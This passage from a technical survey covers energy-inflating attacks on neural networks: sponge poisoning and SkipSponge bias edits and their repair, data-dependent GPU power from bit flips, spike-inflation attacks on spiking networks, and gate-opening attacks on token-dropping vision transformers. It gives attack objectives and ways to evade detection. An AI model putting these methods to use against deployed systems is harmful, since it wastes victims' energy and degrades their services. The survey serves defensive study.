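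In VGG16 on CIFAR-10, sponge poisoning raised the share of positive activations by 10% to 50% in every layer, in some cases to more than 99%. SkipSponge left some layers untouched and raised the share in others by only a few percentage points, so it would be harder to detect by checking activations layer by layer. If SkipSponge has altered a published model or one the company already had, it is simpler to compare the file with a trusted copy, which shows every edited bias. A company whose only copy came from the attacker can't make this comparison.

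A backdoored model could pass all the energy tests if the tester doesn't know the trigger, but the existing backdoor adds so little energy use that missing it would do little harm.

### Repairing one

Cinà and colleagues tested a direct remedy, which is to continue training with the sign of the energy term reversed, so that the network earns a reward for zeros. The results varied with the data:

| Network and data | Energy ratio, poisoned | After repair | Clean model | Accuracy, poisoned to repaired |
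|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.749 | 90.9% to 90.4% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.894 | 0.713 | 0.689 | 87.9% to 85.5% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 0.967 | 0.858 | 0.767 | 92.9% to 92.7% |
| VGG16, GTSRB | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.708 | 93.2% to 90.3% |
| ResNet-18, CelebA | 0.978 | 0.564 | 0.673 | 78.1% to 78.0% |
| VGG16, CelebA | 0.984 | 0.555 | 0.627 | 79.7% to 78.7% |

On face images, the repaired models used less energy than unattacked models, but on traffic signs, VGG16 retained more than four fifths of the added energy use after repair. The repair also takes about as much computation as training a new model, which a company that outsourced its training presumably couldn't afford. Cinà and colleagues conclude that such a company would do better to discard the model.

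te Lintelo and colleagues looked for cheaper repairs. They added random noise to the parameters, or clipped the largest values, until accuracy had fallen by 5%. They also tried fine-pruning, which sets some parameters to zero and then retrains briefly, in this case for 5% of the original training time. Usually these methods target the weights of convolutional layers. They hardly helped there, so te Lintelo and colleagues aimed them at the biases in front of the ReLU layers instead. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the energy increases that remained were:

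| Repair | After SkipSponge | After sponge poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 32.6% |
| Noise on convolutional weights | 4.1% | 32.4% |
| Negative noise on biases | 0.4% | 32.3% |
| Clipping of positive biases | 1.5% | 32.3% |
| Fine-pruning of positive biases | 1.9% | 31.6% |

Bias repair works against SkipSponge here because SkipSponge changes only biases. Fine-pruning raised the accuracy from 86% to 90%, since the retraining recovered most of the loss from the attack. It did less well on other models. On an autoencoder for handwritten digits, it lowered the energy increase only from 13.1% to 10.2%. On StarGAN, it removed about three quarters of the increase but reduced the similarity score from 0.95 to between 0.80 and 0.84, and images at the lower end were visibly blurred.

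Sponge poisoning changes parameters throughout the network, and editing the biases leaves most of its effect in place. Fine-pruning the poisoned VGG16 reduced accuracy from 89% to 75% and saved almost no energy. Retraining with a stronger penalty on large parameters could undo either attack, but accuracy fell whenever it did.

In these tests, the defender adapts to the attack, but the attack stays the same. An attacker who expects bias repair could spread the changes over the weights as well, and the resilience of the sponge-poisoned classifiers suggests that this would work. The attacker would lose some of SkipSponge's advantages, however, by having to alter far more of the model.

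Hasan and colleagues propose ordinary pruning as a defence, because engineers often prune models for small devices anyway. After training, they removed between 10% and 50% of either the weights or the neurons. Removing 10% of the neurons noticeably reduced energy use and inference time, while accuracy stayed about the same. Heavier pruning reduced accuracy, especially when it removed neurons rather than individual weights.

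The fall in a poisoned model's energy use after pruning is weak evidence that pruning removed the poisoning, because pruning lowered the energy use of clean models too. The right comparison is with an equally pruned clean model, but the noisy readings make that comparison unreliable. Setting individual weights to zero should also save little energy on a dense GPU routine. On hardware that skips zero weights, pruning would lower the victim's total energy use whatever the attacker had done, which may be good enough for a battery-powered device.

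### Poisoned models and hostile inputs compared

Brachemi Meftah and colleagues ran several attacks on the same networks with the same simulator. The table gives energy use relative to that of the clean network on ordinary images. The column for small alterations uses the method of Krithivasan and colleagues.

| Network and data | Near-uniform images | Small alterations | Sponge poisoning | Backdoor with trigger |
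|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | +2.2% | +0.2% | +0.6% | +0.8% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | +3.1% | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.5% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | −1.3% | +0.8% | +1.0% | +2.1% |
| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet | +0.5% | +0.2% | +2.4% | +3.1% |

On ResNet-18, images of plain rectangles raised energy use per query more than any form of model tampering did, but on MobileNetV2 tampering raised it more. The survey that made this comparison found a far weaker poisoning effect than two other groups did, so it probably understates how much a determined attacker could raise energy use by training a model from scratch.

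A poisoned model can raise a service's total energy use more than malicious queries do, even if it adds less energy per query, because it affects every query. If an attacker sends 1% of a service's queries and each uses 3% more energy than usual, the total rises by 0.03%. A poisoned model that uses 1% more on every query raises the total by 1%, more than thirty times as much. With a poisoned model, the attacker doesn't need to send any queries, so query limits and filters for odd-looking images don't stop the attack. The maximum increase per query is the same for both kinds of attack.

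The obstacle to altering a model is access, whereas an input attack requires only permission to submit a picture. In sponge poisoning, the attacker must be a contractor who controls the training or someone else able to tamper with it. SkipSponge requires a dishonest employee with access to the model files, or a victim who downloads a model from a public repository without checking its source.

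## Power that depends on data values when no operation is skipped

An ordinary dense GPU routine performs the same number of operations whatever the input. The energy per operation still varies with the data, because a circuit uses energy mainly when its bits change, so power draw can differ noticeably between inputs.

### Counting bit flips

A multiplier receives new numbers in each clock cycle. If a bit of the new number equals the bit it replaces, the wire that carries it stays as it was. If the two differ, the wire charges or discharges, and gates further along may switch too. The number of bits in which two numbers a and b differ is their Hamming distance:

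HD(a, b) = Σ_i (a_i ⊕ b_i)

Here a_i and b_i are the i-th bits of the two numbers, and ⊕ gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

*Improving Efficiency in Neural Network Accelerator Using Operands Hamming Distance Optimization* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of four two-bit weights that enter a multiplier one after another. The first row below is the paper's sequence, and the other rows show the effect of changing the order or the values.

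| Sequence | Flips at each step | Total flips |
|---|---|---|
| 00, 11, 00, 11 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |
| 00, 00, 11, 11 | 0, 2, 0 | 2 |
| 11, 11, 11, 11 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 00, 00, 00, 00 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Power depends less on the size of the numbers than on how many bits change from one number to the next. In the usual format for signed 8-bit integers, going from 127 to 126 flips one bit, while going from 1 to −1 flips seven. A run of zeros saves energy because the input doesn't change and the adder after the multiplier keeps receiving a product of zero. A single zero between two large values saves much less, because the input bits flip to zero and then back.

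To test the link with energy, Li and colleagues simulated a finished circuit layout, using the weights of MobileNetV2 and random activations as inputs. The energy of the datapath (the arithmetic units and the wires between them) rose almost linearly with the number of flips. For a given number of flips, the length of the sequence made no difference. The datapath uses 40% to 70% of the total energy in many accelerators. Li and colleagues cut datapath energy by a factor of 2.85 on average by reordering the weights and retraining the network to reduce flips.

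### Slower matrix products on CPUs

Bit flips can also affect speed. Cornebize and Legrand (2019), in *DGEMM performance is data-dependent*, discovered this by accident while modelling a supercomputer benchmark. The benchmark uses DGEMM, the standard routine for multiplying matrices of 64-bit numbers, and their own timings of the routine did not match those inside the benchmark. They had expected the matrices' contents not to affect the timings, because DGEMM follows the same steps whatever the values.

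An experiment on servers with Intel Xeon processors used 2,048 by 2,048 matrices filled in three ways: with one repeated constant, with values rising evenly from 0 to 1, and with random values between 0 and 1. Computation was fastest on the constant matrices, slower on the rising values, and slowest on the random ones. The processors also ran at higher clock frequencies on constant matrices than on random ones.

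The intermediate result for rising values helped to rule out other explanations. A processor that cached the results of repeated multiplications, or an operating system that stored identical memory pages only once, would speed up work on constant matrices but not on rising values, which never repeat. Neighbouring values in a rising sequence share many bits, however, so they should cause fewer bit flips than random values and more than a constant.

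Cornebize and Legrand then tested bit flips more directly. They generated random values but made some of the low-order bits identical in every element. As the elements shared more bits, the clock frequency rose and the run got shorter. They saw the same effect on two other clusters.

The contents of the matrices affected speed on five of the nine clusters tested. The other four, three with Intel processors and one with AMD, ran equally fast on all matrices. The tests recorded time and clock frequency but not power, so bit flips may still have made those processors draw more power on random data without forcing them to slow down.

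### 1.74 times the energy per operation

In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) measured the power used by an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU rated at 400 watts, while it ran DGEMM on matrices of 16,384 by 16,384. In one test every element of a matrix had the same value, and in the other every element was random. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their power and speed figures.

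| | Fixed values | Random values |
|---|---|---|
| Average power | 239 W | 398 W |
| Speed (trillion operations per second) | 19.4 | 18.6 |
| Energy per operation | 12.3 pJ | 21.4 pJ |
| Energy for one matrix product | 108 J | 188 J |

Random values raised power by 67% and reduced speed by about 4%. Dividing power by speed gives the energy per operation, so the increase in energy is

(398 / 18.6) / (239 / 19.4) ≈ 1.74

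Bhalachandra and colleagues attribute the extra 159 watts to switching in the arithmetic units and in the memory and registers that supply them. Each of the A100's 3,456 units for 64-bit arithmetic takes in 192 bits per cycle, so more than 660,000 input bits can flip each cycle.

Another test used matrices that were half zeros and half random values. These matrices drew less power than fully random ones when the zeros were in a few large blocks. As the blocks became smaller and more evenly spread, power rose until it matched that of a fully random matrix. Even a checkerboard of zeros and a single repeated value drew nearly the full 400 watts. This fits the explanation that changes between successive values affect power more than the values themselves.

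The match in power between half-zero and fully random matrices is weak evidence that they use the same energy per operation, because the fully random matrix already drew almost the maximum power. If both reached the limit, they would draw the same power even if one used less energy per operation. The difference would then appear in the running time, which the paper doesn't give for these patterns.

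The effect was smaller on an AMD server processor, where random values raised power from 158 to 188 watts, or 19%, and hardly changed the running time. At 188 watts, it was using only 67% of its rated power.

### Which patterns draw more power

Neural networks usually run at lower precision than DGEMM. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024) tested 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers and 8-bit integers on a 300-watt version of the A100. They also tested 16-bit numbers on its tensor cores, the units that multiply small blocks of a matrix at once. How they filled the matrices changed power by up to 38%, while the running time for each number format stayed constant to within microseconds, so energy changed by the same proportion as power. This is close to the earlier A100 result, where fixed values drew 40% less power than random ones.

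| Change to the matrices | Effect on power |
|---|---|
| Wider spread around a mean of zero | No significant change |
| Larger mean with the same spread | Can fall for floating-point numbers |
| Fewer distinct values | Falls |
| More random bits, whether high-order or low-order | Rises |
| Sorting the values | Can fall, most when similar values meet in the multiplication |
| More zeros in unsorted matrices | Falls |
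| More zeros in sorted floating-point matrices | Rises at first, with a peak at 30–40% zeros |

Bit flips would explain most of these results. Floating-point numbers close to a large mean tend to share their sign, their exponent and the first bits of their fraction. Adding zeros to a sorted matrix interrupts long runs of similar numbers, which can cause more flips than the zeros prevent.

Gregersen and colleagues present bit flips only as a hypothesis. Across all their floating-point tests, power tended to be lower, with exceptions, when the two matrices had more matching bits or when their elements contained fewer 1s. The trends were similar on the older V100 and the newer H100, and weaker on the RTX 6000, a workstation GPU.

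The results on zeros mean that an attack that reduces activation sparsity could raise power a little even on a GPU that skips no operations. Shumailov and colleagues' GPU tests of sponge images showed that any such increase is hard to detect in a real network.

### What a power limit changes

Random data slowed some of these processors but not others, probably because of power limits. A GPU has a maximum board power, about 400 watts for the H100 NVL and 1,000 watts for the newer B200. When a workload exceeds this limit, the chip's firmware lowers the clock frequency and voltage until the power is back within it.

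Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, model the energy of a matrix routine as

E = P₀·t + Σ_d v_d² Σ_u e_u·n_u

- P₀ is the constant background power and t the running time.
- d is a part of the chip with its own voltage, such as the cores or the cache.
- v_d is the voltage of that part relative to its voltage at the highest clock frequency.
- n_u is the number of events of type u, such as multiplications or bytes moved.
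- e_u is the energy of one such event at the highest clock frequency.

On a chip that skips zeros, an attack on sparsity raises n_u. Data that flips more bits raises e_u and leaves n_u unchanged. The model takes only event counts as input and treats e_u as fixed.

At the power limit, the clock settles at the frequency where E/t equals the limit, P_cap. The running time is therefore

t = E / P_cap

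and a job that needs 5% more energy takes about 5% longer. Liu and colleagues confirmed this relationship on a B200 with a matrix routine that moved less data. It took 0.6% more clock cycles than the best routine in Nvidia's own library but used 5.6% less energy, and it ran 5.19% faster.

Suppose a GPU with a 400-watt limit draws 100 watts in the background and 250 watts for switching, and finishes a job in 10 seconds. The table shows what happens when the data causes more switching.

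| Data and power limit | Power | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 350 W | 10.0 s | 3,500 J |
| 10% more switching | 375 W | 10.0 s | 3,750 J |
| 40% more switching, no limit | 450 W | 10.0 s | 4,500 J |
| 40% more switching, clock falls but voltage doesn't | 400 W | 11.7 s | 4,667 J |
| 40% more switching, voltage falls in proportion to the clock | 400 W | 10.5 s | 4,211 J |

The extra switching raises power without changing the run time until power reaches the limit, after which it lengthens the run. The job's energy can then be higher or lower than without a limit, depending on how far the voltage falls. Liu and colleagues find that voltage falls much less than clock frequency at the limit, so real GPUs are probably closer to the fourth row than the fifth.

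This explains the differences between the experiments. With random values, the 400-watt A100 drew 398 watts and slowed down. The AMD processor stayed well below its rated power and kept its speed. Gregersen and colleagues chose a matrix size so that their A100 would not consistently throttle. The explanation is still an inference for the A100 that slowed down, because Bhalachandra and colleagues report no clock frequencies.

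An attacker can't use busier data to make a GPU that already runs at its limit any hotter, but can make it answer more slowly and use more energy per answer. Liu and colleagues write that matrix routines regularly reach the limit in the training of language models and in prefill, the stage in which a model processes a prompt before writing its answer. The average load over whole requests can be lower. In *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026), an H100 serving three language models drew between 184 and 535 watts on average, depending on the clock setting. At the highest setting, 1,980 megahertz, it throttled to a median of 1,830.

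### Matrix timings on a newer GPU

Benchmarkers have repeatedly discovered the effect by accident. He (2024), in *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!*, noticed it while comparing two matrix libraries. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, noticed it while comparing two ways of moving data between GPUs in a system for training language models. One method seemed to speed up the matrix products, but the two tests had used different weights. The advantage disappeared when both tests used the same weights and routing.

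They then timed matrix products on one Nvidia B300 GPU, changing only the weight values. The grouped product combines eight separate matrix products in one call, as a mixture-of-experts model does for its experts.

| Weight values | Grouped product | Single dense product |
|---|---|---|
| Normal random | 31.1 ms | 24.7 ms |
| Uniform random | 31.7 ms | 25.8 ms |
| Random sign, fixed size | 26.0 ms | 24.2 ms |
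| One constant | 20.6 ms | 24.4 ms |
| All zeros | 18.9 ms | 19.4 ms |

Zero weights cut the grouped product's time by 39% and the dense product's by 21%. Constant weights cut the grouped product's time by 34% but hardly affected the dense product, and a simple count of bit flips in the weights doesn't explain this contrast. The two random distributions, which are the closest to a real model's weights, differed by only 2% and 4%.

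These figures come from a single run, with five timed calls per case and no record of power or clock frequency. Tao and colleagues therefore can't say whether the GPU reached its power limit or whether bit flips caused the differences. In a separate stress test that changed the shapes of the matrices but not their values, they confirmed that the power limit slows B300s. With very large matrices, the limiter was active in 99.3% of readings, the median clock fell from 1,174 to 960 megahertz, and throughput fell by 15%.

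### Could an attacker use this?

An attacker could in principle choose inputs whose activations flip more bits, which would raise the power or running time of a GPU doing dense computation without adding any operations. No published attack appears to have done this through the inputs of a real model.

*Bit2Watt* (2026) describes the nearest published attack, which makes a GPU's power swing by changing how much work the GPU does at each moment rather than the data values it processes. The attacker controls the workload and switches it between heavy and light phases. In one version, the attacker hides the switching in the program that trains a language model. The attack requires permission to run code on the GPU, which someone who only sends queries doesn't have.

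An attacker who controls the inputs can probably increase power by much less than a factor of 1.74. That figure compares random matrices with matrices of one repeated value, and no working network has weights that are all the same. Li and colleagues found that successive weights in two trained image networks differed in about half their bits, as random bits would. An ordinary workload is therefore closer to the random case, at least for the weights. Using more power than the random case would require successive numbers that differ in most of their bits. Activations may allow a larger increase, especially in ReLU networks with many zeros, but these experiments did not measure how many bits flip between successive activations.

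The attacker also has limited control over the values being multiplied. They choose the first layer's inputs, but later activations also depend on the weights, and normalisation pulls the activations' mean and scale back towards fixed values. The order in which values reach a multiplier depends on how the GPU divides the work among its threads. Even Bhalachandra and colleagues, who could choose every value in both matrices, found it very difficult to work out which matrix would produce a given rate of switching. A black-box attacker could try inputs and measure the response time, but only a GPU at its power limit would slow down, and the differences in response time might be smaller than the normal variation between requests. If the service processes several users' inputs together, the attacker controls only some of the values.

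Inputs that raise energy use on zero-skipping chips may not raise it on dense GPUs. A nearly uniform image leaves fewer zeros, but it also makes the activations at neighbouring positions nearly the same. If the GPU processes those positions one after another, fewer bits flip, and it could draw less power than it would for an ordinary photograph. An attacker would have to search directly for inputs that cause more bit flips. A fair test would compare those inputs with ordinary ones of the same size, on the same model and at a fixed clock frequency.

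Someone who can edit the weights could raise flips more directly, by searching for a worse order in which to process a layer's output channels. Reordering the channels leaves the network's answers the same. Li and colleagues used it, among other methods, to reduce flips, and in five layers of MobileNetV2 reordering alone cut them by 15% to 35%. If an attacker raised flips by as much, and the datapath used 40% to 70% of the accelerator's energy, those layers would use roughly 6% to 24% more energy. Nobody seems to have tried this either.

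## Spiking networks, where energy follows activity

The number of operations in a spiking neural network depends on the input, unlike in a dense GPU routine, because a silent neuron causes no work in the neurons it connects to. These networks run on brain-inspired chips called neuromorphic chips. Much of the published work uses Intel's Loihi, a research chip from 2018 with 128 cores and up to 131,072 neurons.

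### From spikes to joules

A spiking neuron keeps a running total, called its membrane potential. Time advances in steps, and at each step:

1. Every spike that arrives adds the weight of its connection, positive or negative, to the total.
2. Part of the total leaks away.
3. If the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires. It sends a spike to every neuron it connects to, and its own total drops.

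All spikes are the same size, so a strong signal shows up as more frequent or earlier firing. According to *Loihi Architecture overview* (Davies, 2019), the chip's cores update their neurons at each step, and each neuron above its threshold sends messages to the cores that hold its targets. Those cores then look up the weight of each connection and add it to the target's total. Each lookup and its addition together count as one synaptic operation, or SynOp.

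The number of connections that leave a neuron is its fan-out. If neuron n has fan-out F_n and fires S_n times during an inference, then

SynOps = Σ_n F_n · S_n

E = SynOps × 23.6 pJ

where 23.6 picojoules is the published energy of one synaptic operation on the first Loihi. Most of it probably goes on reading the weight. Oh and Lee (2026), in *SpikeBill*, estimate about 23 picojoules for the same operation on Loihi 2, while a bare addition takes 0.9 on an older 45-nanometre process.

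Suppose a network has two groups of neurons, and each group fires 1,000 times in total. Neurons in the first group have a fan-out of 200, and those in the second have a fan-out of 10.

| Firing | Spikes | SynOps | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input | 2,000 | 210,000 | 4.96 µJ |
| First group fires twice as often | 3,000 | 410,000 | 9.68 µJ |
| Second group fires twice as often | 3,000 | 220,000 | 5.19 µJ |

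Both changes add 1,000 spikes, but one nearly doubles the energy and the other raises it by 5%. A rise in spike count therefore predicts the rise in energy poorly unless the fan-outs are known.

### Images converted to spikes

In 2022, Krithivasan, Sen, Raghunathan and two co-authors published SpikeAttack, an attack on spiking networks. The networks classified photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. A spiking network can't take a brightness value as input, so a converter turned each pixel into a random train of spikes, with more spikes for brighter pixels. The attacker made small changes to the pixels, within a fixed distance of the original image, to make the network fire more without changing its answer.

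Spike activity rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 and energy by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The network kept its original prediction for more than about 95% of the images.

### Flipping individual events

Engineers mostly want spiking networks for sensors that produce spikes themselves. In an event camera, each pixel sends a signal only when the light reaching it brightens or dims, and a silicon cochlea does something similar for sound. SpikeAttack doesn't work on this data because an event is either present or absent, so the attacker can't change it slightly.

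Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026), in *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, designed an attack for event-based inputs. The input is a grid of zeros and ones, with one position for each combination of pixel (or sound frequency), event type and time step. The attacker knows the network's weights and adds or removes events by flipping values in the grid. The number of flips measures the size of the alteration.

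To choose the flips by gradient, the attack gives each position a flip strength m, which can take values between 0 and 1 during the search. If x is the original value, the altered value is

x + (1 − x)·m − x·m

This equals m where there was no event and 1 − m where there was one. The program rounds the result to 0 or 1 before running the network, so the network always receives a valid input. Rounding has no useful slope, so the program ignores it when calculating gradients. The search then adjusts the flip strengths to minimise

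w₁ Σ_n max(0, T − S_n) + w₂ / (S_c + 10⁻⁷) + w₃ Var(x − x′)

- T is the number of time steps and S_n the number of times neuron n fires. The first term falls by one for every extra spike, until the neuron fires at every step.
- S_c is the spike count of the output neuron for the original prediction. The second term rewards the attacker for keeping that neuron active.
- x′ is the altered input. The third term discourages flips but sets no firm limit on them.
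- w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the balance, which Raptis and Stratigopoulos tuned for each data set.

The search may have an advantage over the attacks on ReLU networks, where a silent unit gives no gradient. A spike has no usable derivative either, so programs for training spiking networks compute gradients from a smooth approximation. This approximation can have a nonzero slope below the threshold, which the search can use to make a silent neuron fire.

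Raptis and Stratigopoulos trained a network on each of three data sets. NMNIST contains handwritten digits recorded by a moving event camera, with 693,600 positions per input. SHD contains spoken digits, with 175,000 positions per input, and DVS Gesture contains hand and arm movements, with 47.5 million. The table gives the results on the full test sets.

| Data set | Flips per input | Spikes | SynOps | Predictions kept | Accuracy |
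|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMNIST | 5,494 | 1.87× | 1.50× | 99.5% | 98.2% to 97.7% |
| SHD | 2,167 | 1.80× | 1.61× | 99.9% | 76.2% to 76.1% |
| DVS Gesture | 54,569 | 2.46× | 2.60× | 98.5% | 86.7% to 85.2% |

On the two digit sets, SynOps rose much less than spikes, so many of the extra spikes must have come from neurons with a low fan-out. The objective counts all spikes equally. An attacker might raise SynOps further by weighting each neuron by its fan-out, much as Krithivasan and colleagues weighted layers by their energy on the target chip.

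The flips on DVS Gesture change only 0.11% of the input positions, but nearly all of those positions are already empty. *An Efficient Spiking Neural Network for Recognizing Gestures with a DVS Camera* (2020) gives an average event rate of 98 per millisecond for this data set, or about 142,000 events per 1,450-millisecond input. If nearly all the flips add events, the attack increases the number of events by about 38%. A monitor that counts events might detect this increase, although the rate also varies between gestures and between recordings of the same gesture.

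### One mask for every input

On an Nvidia A100, the search took an average of 241 seconds per gesture, 4.6 seconds per written digit and 1.1 seconds per spoken digit. This is too slow for a live camera, so Raptis and Stratigopoulos also built a single mask of flips for each data set, which the attacker prepares in advance and applies to every input.

They ran ten training examples per class through the network and calculated how much flipping each position would increase firing on average. The mask flips the positions where the increase is largest, with some randomness in the choice. Building the mask takes about a minute. Applying it takes one exclusive-or operation per position, which removes any event already present at a flipped position and otherwise adds one.

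| Data set | Flips in mask | Spikes | SynOps | Predictions kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMNIST | 2,936 | 1.39× | 1.19× | 91% | 98.2% to 90.2% |
| SHD | 304 | 1.33× | 1.24× | 73% | 76.2% to 65.8% |
| DVS Gesture | 30,465 | 1.05× | 1.09× | 89% | 86.7% to 81.1% |

The mask is weaker partly because a flip that excites the network on one input may do little on another. It also contains fewer flips and comes from a single averaged gradient instead of a repeated search. No step in its construction preserves the network's predictions, but each class would pull the mask in a different direction, and Raptis and Stratigopoulos expected these pulls to cancel out.

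They write that the mask delivers 43% to 74% of the per-sample attack's spike inflation. Those percentages compare total spike factors, such as 1.05 with 2.46 on DVS Gesture, so a mask that added no spikes would still score 41% on that dataset. Counting only added spikes, the mask achieves about 3% of the per-sample attack's effect on DVS Gesture, 41% on SHD and 45% on NMNIST.

It is also easier to notice. Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 10.4 percentage points, and on NMNIST the network settled on its answer about 42 steps later in a 300-step input. The attack on individual inputs had made it settle about 32 steps earlier.

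The mask's main advantage is that a compromised camera driver could apply it indefinitely with almost no computation. Raptis and Stratigopoulos also suggest stuck pixels, a fixed light in the camera's view or a steady sound near the microphone, but these seem harder to use. The camera records only changes, so a steady light causes no events. A flickering light would have to match the mask's pattern in time with the start of each input. A stuck pixel can add events but can't remove them. The experiments applied the mask in software, so they don't show that any of the physical versions would work.

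### Lowering the firing threshold

An attacker who can alter the stored model can make neurons fire more on every input. EOS, which Yang and colleagues published in 2024, does this by flipping a few bits in the firing thresholds. It flips them using Rowhammer, which means accessing rows of a DRAM chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change.

Flipping one bit of a neuron's threshold can make it fire much more often. A threshold of 96 is 01100000 in binary, and flipping the second bit from the left gives 00100000, or 32. If the neuron gains 8 units per step and nothing leaks away, it now fires every 4 steps instead of every 12. The extra spikes can make the neurons that receive them fire more too, unless the connections have negative weights.

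Lowering a threshold resembles SkipSponge's method of raising biases and carries the same risk to accuracy. *Analysis of Power-Oriented Fault Injection Attacks on Spiking Neural Networks*, by Nagarajan, Li and colleagues, reports that disturbing the power supply of spiking networks cut their accuracy by as much as 85.65%. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has to choose the bits carefully.

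Loihi's cores hold their working data in on-chip SRAM, which Rowhammer doesn't affect, so the attacker would probably have to corrupt a copy of the model in the host computer's DRAM before the host loads it onto the chip.

### Are spiking networks more exposed?

Raptis and Stratigopoulos argue that the link between activity and energy creates a weakness with "no clean analogue in dense neural networks". Their claim is fair for dense GPU routines, but accelerators that skip zeros have a similar weakness.

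Spiking networks differ from those accelerators mainly in how much an attack can increase the work. If half of a ReLU network's activations are zero, making them all nonzero can at most double the work. If a spiking network's neurons fire in 5% of the time steps on average, firing at every step would multiply the SynOps by about 20. Raptis and Stratigopoulos write that an attacker can push activity "arbitrarily close to its saturation point", but their best result is a 2.6-fold increase, which would be close to saturation only if the neurons had already been firing in more than a third of all steps.

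The energy figures are estimates, not measurements on a chip, and are less certain than the SynOp counts. Multiplying the counts by 23.6 picojoules gives 8.98 millijoules for an ordinary gesture, 22.22 under the per-sample attack and 9.79 with the mask. Raptis and Stratigopoulos point out that these estimates leave out static power and membrane potential updates.

The estimates leave out static power, which made up 58% to 88% of the total in measured Loihi 2 workloads that Oh and Lee cite. For the first Loihi, they give a static power of up to 0.07 watts per chip. Davies, Wild and colleagues (2021) say in *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* that real-time applications commonly run at one millisecond per step. At that pace a gesture takes 1.45 seconds, during which one chip could use about 101 millijoules of static energy. The next table adds this to the estimates, assuming that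 the network fits on one chip and the attack doesn't lengthen the run.

| Energy counted | Ordinary gesture | Per-sample attack | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynOps only | 8.98 mJ | 22.22 mJ (+147%) | 9.79 mJ (+9%) |
| With static power, ten times real-time speed | 19.1 mJ | 32.4 mJ (+69%) | 19.9 mJ (+4%) |
| With static power, real-time speed | 110.5 mJ | 123.7 mJ (+12%) | 111.3 mJ (+0.7%) |

The last row is the closest match for a battery-powered device that watches a live camera, which is the kind of device the attack is supposed to threaten. Raptis and Stratigopoulos calculate that the mask would waste about 7 watt-hours over a year at one inference per second. That averages 0.8 milliwatts, while a single idle chip may draw 70 milliwatts.

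The membrane updates probably matter less. Oh and Lee give their energy use on the first Loihi as 51.2 picojoules per neuron per step, whether or not the neuron fires. At that rate, a network of 10,000 neurons would use 0.74 millijoules on membrane updates over one gesture. In one spiking network in *Beyond Low-Pass Dynamics* (2026), such updates made up about 6% of the estimated energy, not counting static power.

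Other omissions could make the attack look weaker than it is. The SynOp formula, as Raptis and Stratigopoulos write it, starts with the first hidden layer, so it leaves out the operations that the added input events cause directly. Oh and Lee also treat 23.6 picojoules as the low end of a range that extends to 35.5. When Loihi runs as fast as it can, a step with more spikes may take longer, which would raise static energy too. Raptis and Stratigopoulos report delays in steps, so their figures wouldn't show whether each step took longer.

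The spike counts may be wrong. Oh and Lee compared the rules that training software uses for spikes with the rules on the chip, which delay each spike by a step and reset neurons differently. For one convolutional network that recognises gestures, the software's rules gave energy estimates 74% to 80% higher than the chip's rules did. If the attacked networks behave similarly, the energy estimates with and without the attack are both too high, and the correct ratio between them could be higher or lower.

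The absolute increase in energy also depends heavily on which network is attacked. *CarSNN* (2021) lists an earlier gesture network on Loihi at 0.54 millijoules, about a seventeenth of the estimate for the network that Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked. If the per-sample attack multiplied the Loihi network's energy by the same factor of 2.6, it would add about 0.9 millijoules per gesture, compared with 13 for the network they attacked.

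## Forcing skipped tokens, channels and low-precision arithmetic back to full cost

Zero-skipping chips and spiking networks leave out work one value at a time. Conditional computation leaves out whole layers, channels or tokens. A small calculation inside the network, called a gate, determines for each input which of them to compute. In a network that can skip layers, layer l turns its input x_l into

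x_(l+1) = g_l · F_l(x_l) + (1 − g_l) · x_l

Here F_l is the layer's usual calculation, and g_l is 1 if a gate score G_l reaches a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. When g_l is 0, the program skips the layer and passes x_l on unchanged.

Gating can save energy even on ordinary GPUs and CPUs, which gain little from scattered zeros. If a gate removes half the rows of a matrix, the program can give the GPU a matrix half the size. An attacker who opens the gates restores the skipped work, even if the victim has no special-purpose chip. At most, the attack can raise energy use to that of the full network plus the energy the gates use.

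### Image tokens that a transformer drops

A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and turns each into a list of d numbers, a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16, and the network adds a class token, from which it calculates the answer. In each block, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and a small network then processes each token separately. With N tokens, a block needs about

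12·N·d² + 2·N²·d

multiplications. DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, has 12 blocks and d = 384, which makes about 4.5 billion multiplications per image. This is close to the published 4.6 GFLOPs, meaning billions of operations, with a multiplication and the addition after it counted as one. Papers on the subject stress that cost grows with the square of the number of tokens, but the squared term is only 8% of the total here. Dropping half the tokens therefore saves about half the work.

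Attackers have concentrated on three methods of dropping tokens:

- ATS scores each token by its weight in the class token's attention step, then samples tokens according to their scores and drops those it never picks.
- AdaViT adds small decision networks, which switch off tokens, whole blocks, or some of the parallel attention calculations (heads) within a block.
- A-ViT gives each token a halting score in every block and drops the token once its running total passes a threshold.

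### Small changes that keep the tokens

Yehezkel, Zolfi and colleagues (2024), in *DeSparsify*, attacked all three. They changed each colour value in an image by at most 16 of its 256 levels, using the network's gradients to minimise

L = L_atk + λ·L_cls

L_cls penalises changes in the network's class scores so that the answer stays the same. L_atk depends on the method under attack. For A-ViT, L_atk pushes the running totals towards zero so that tokens never reach the halting threshold. For AdaViT, it pushes every decision towards "keep".

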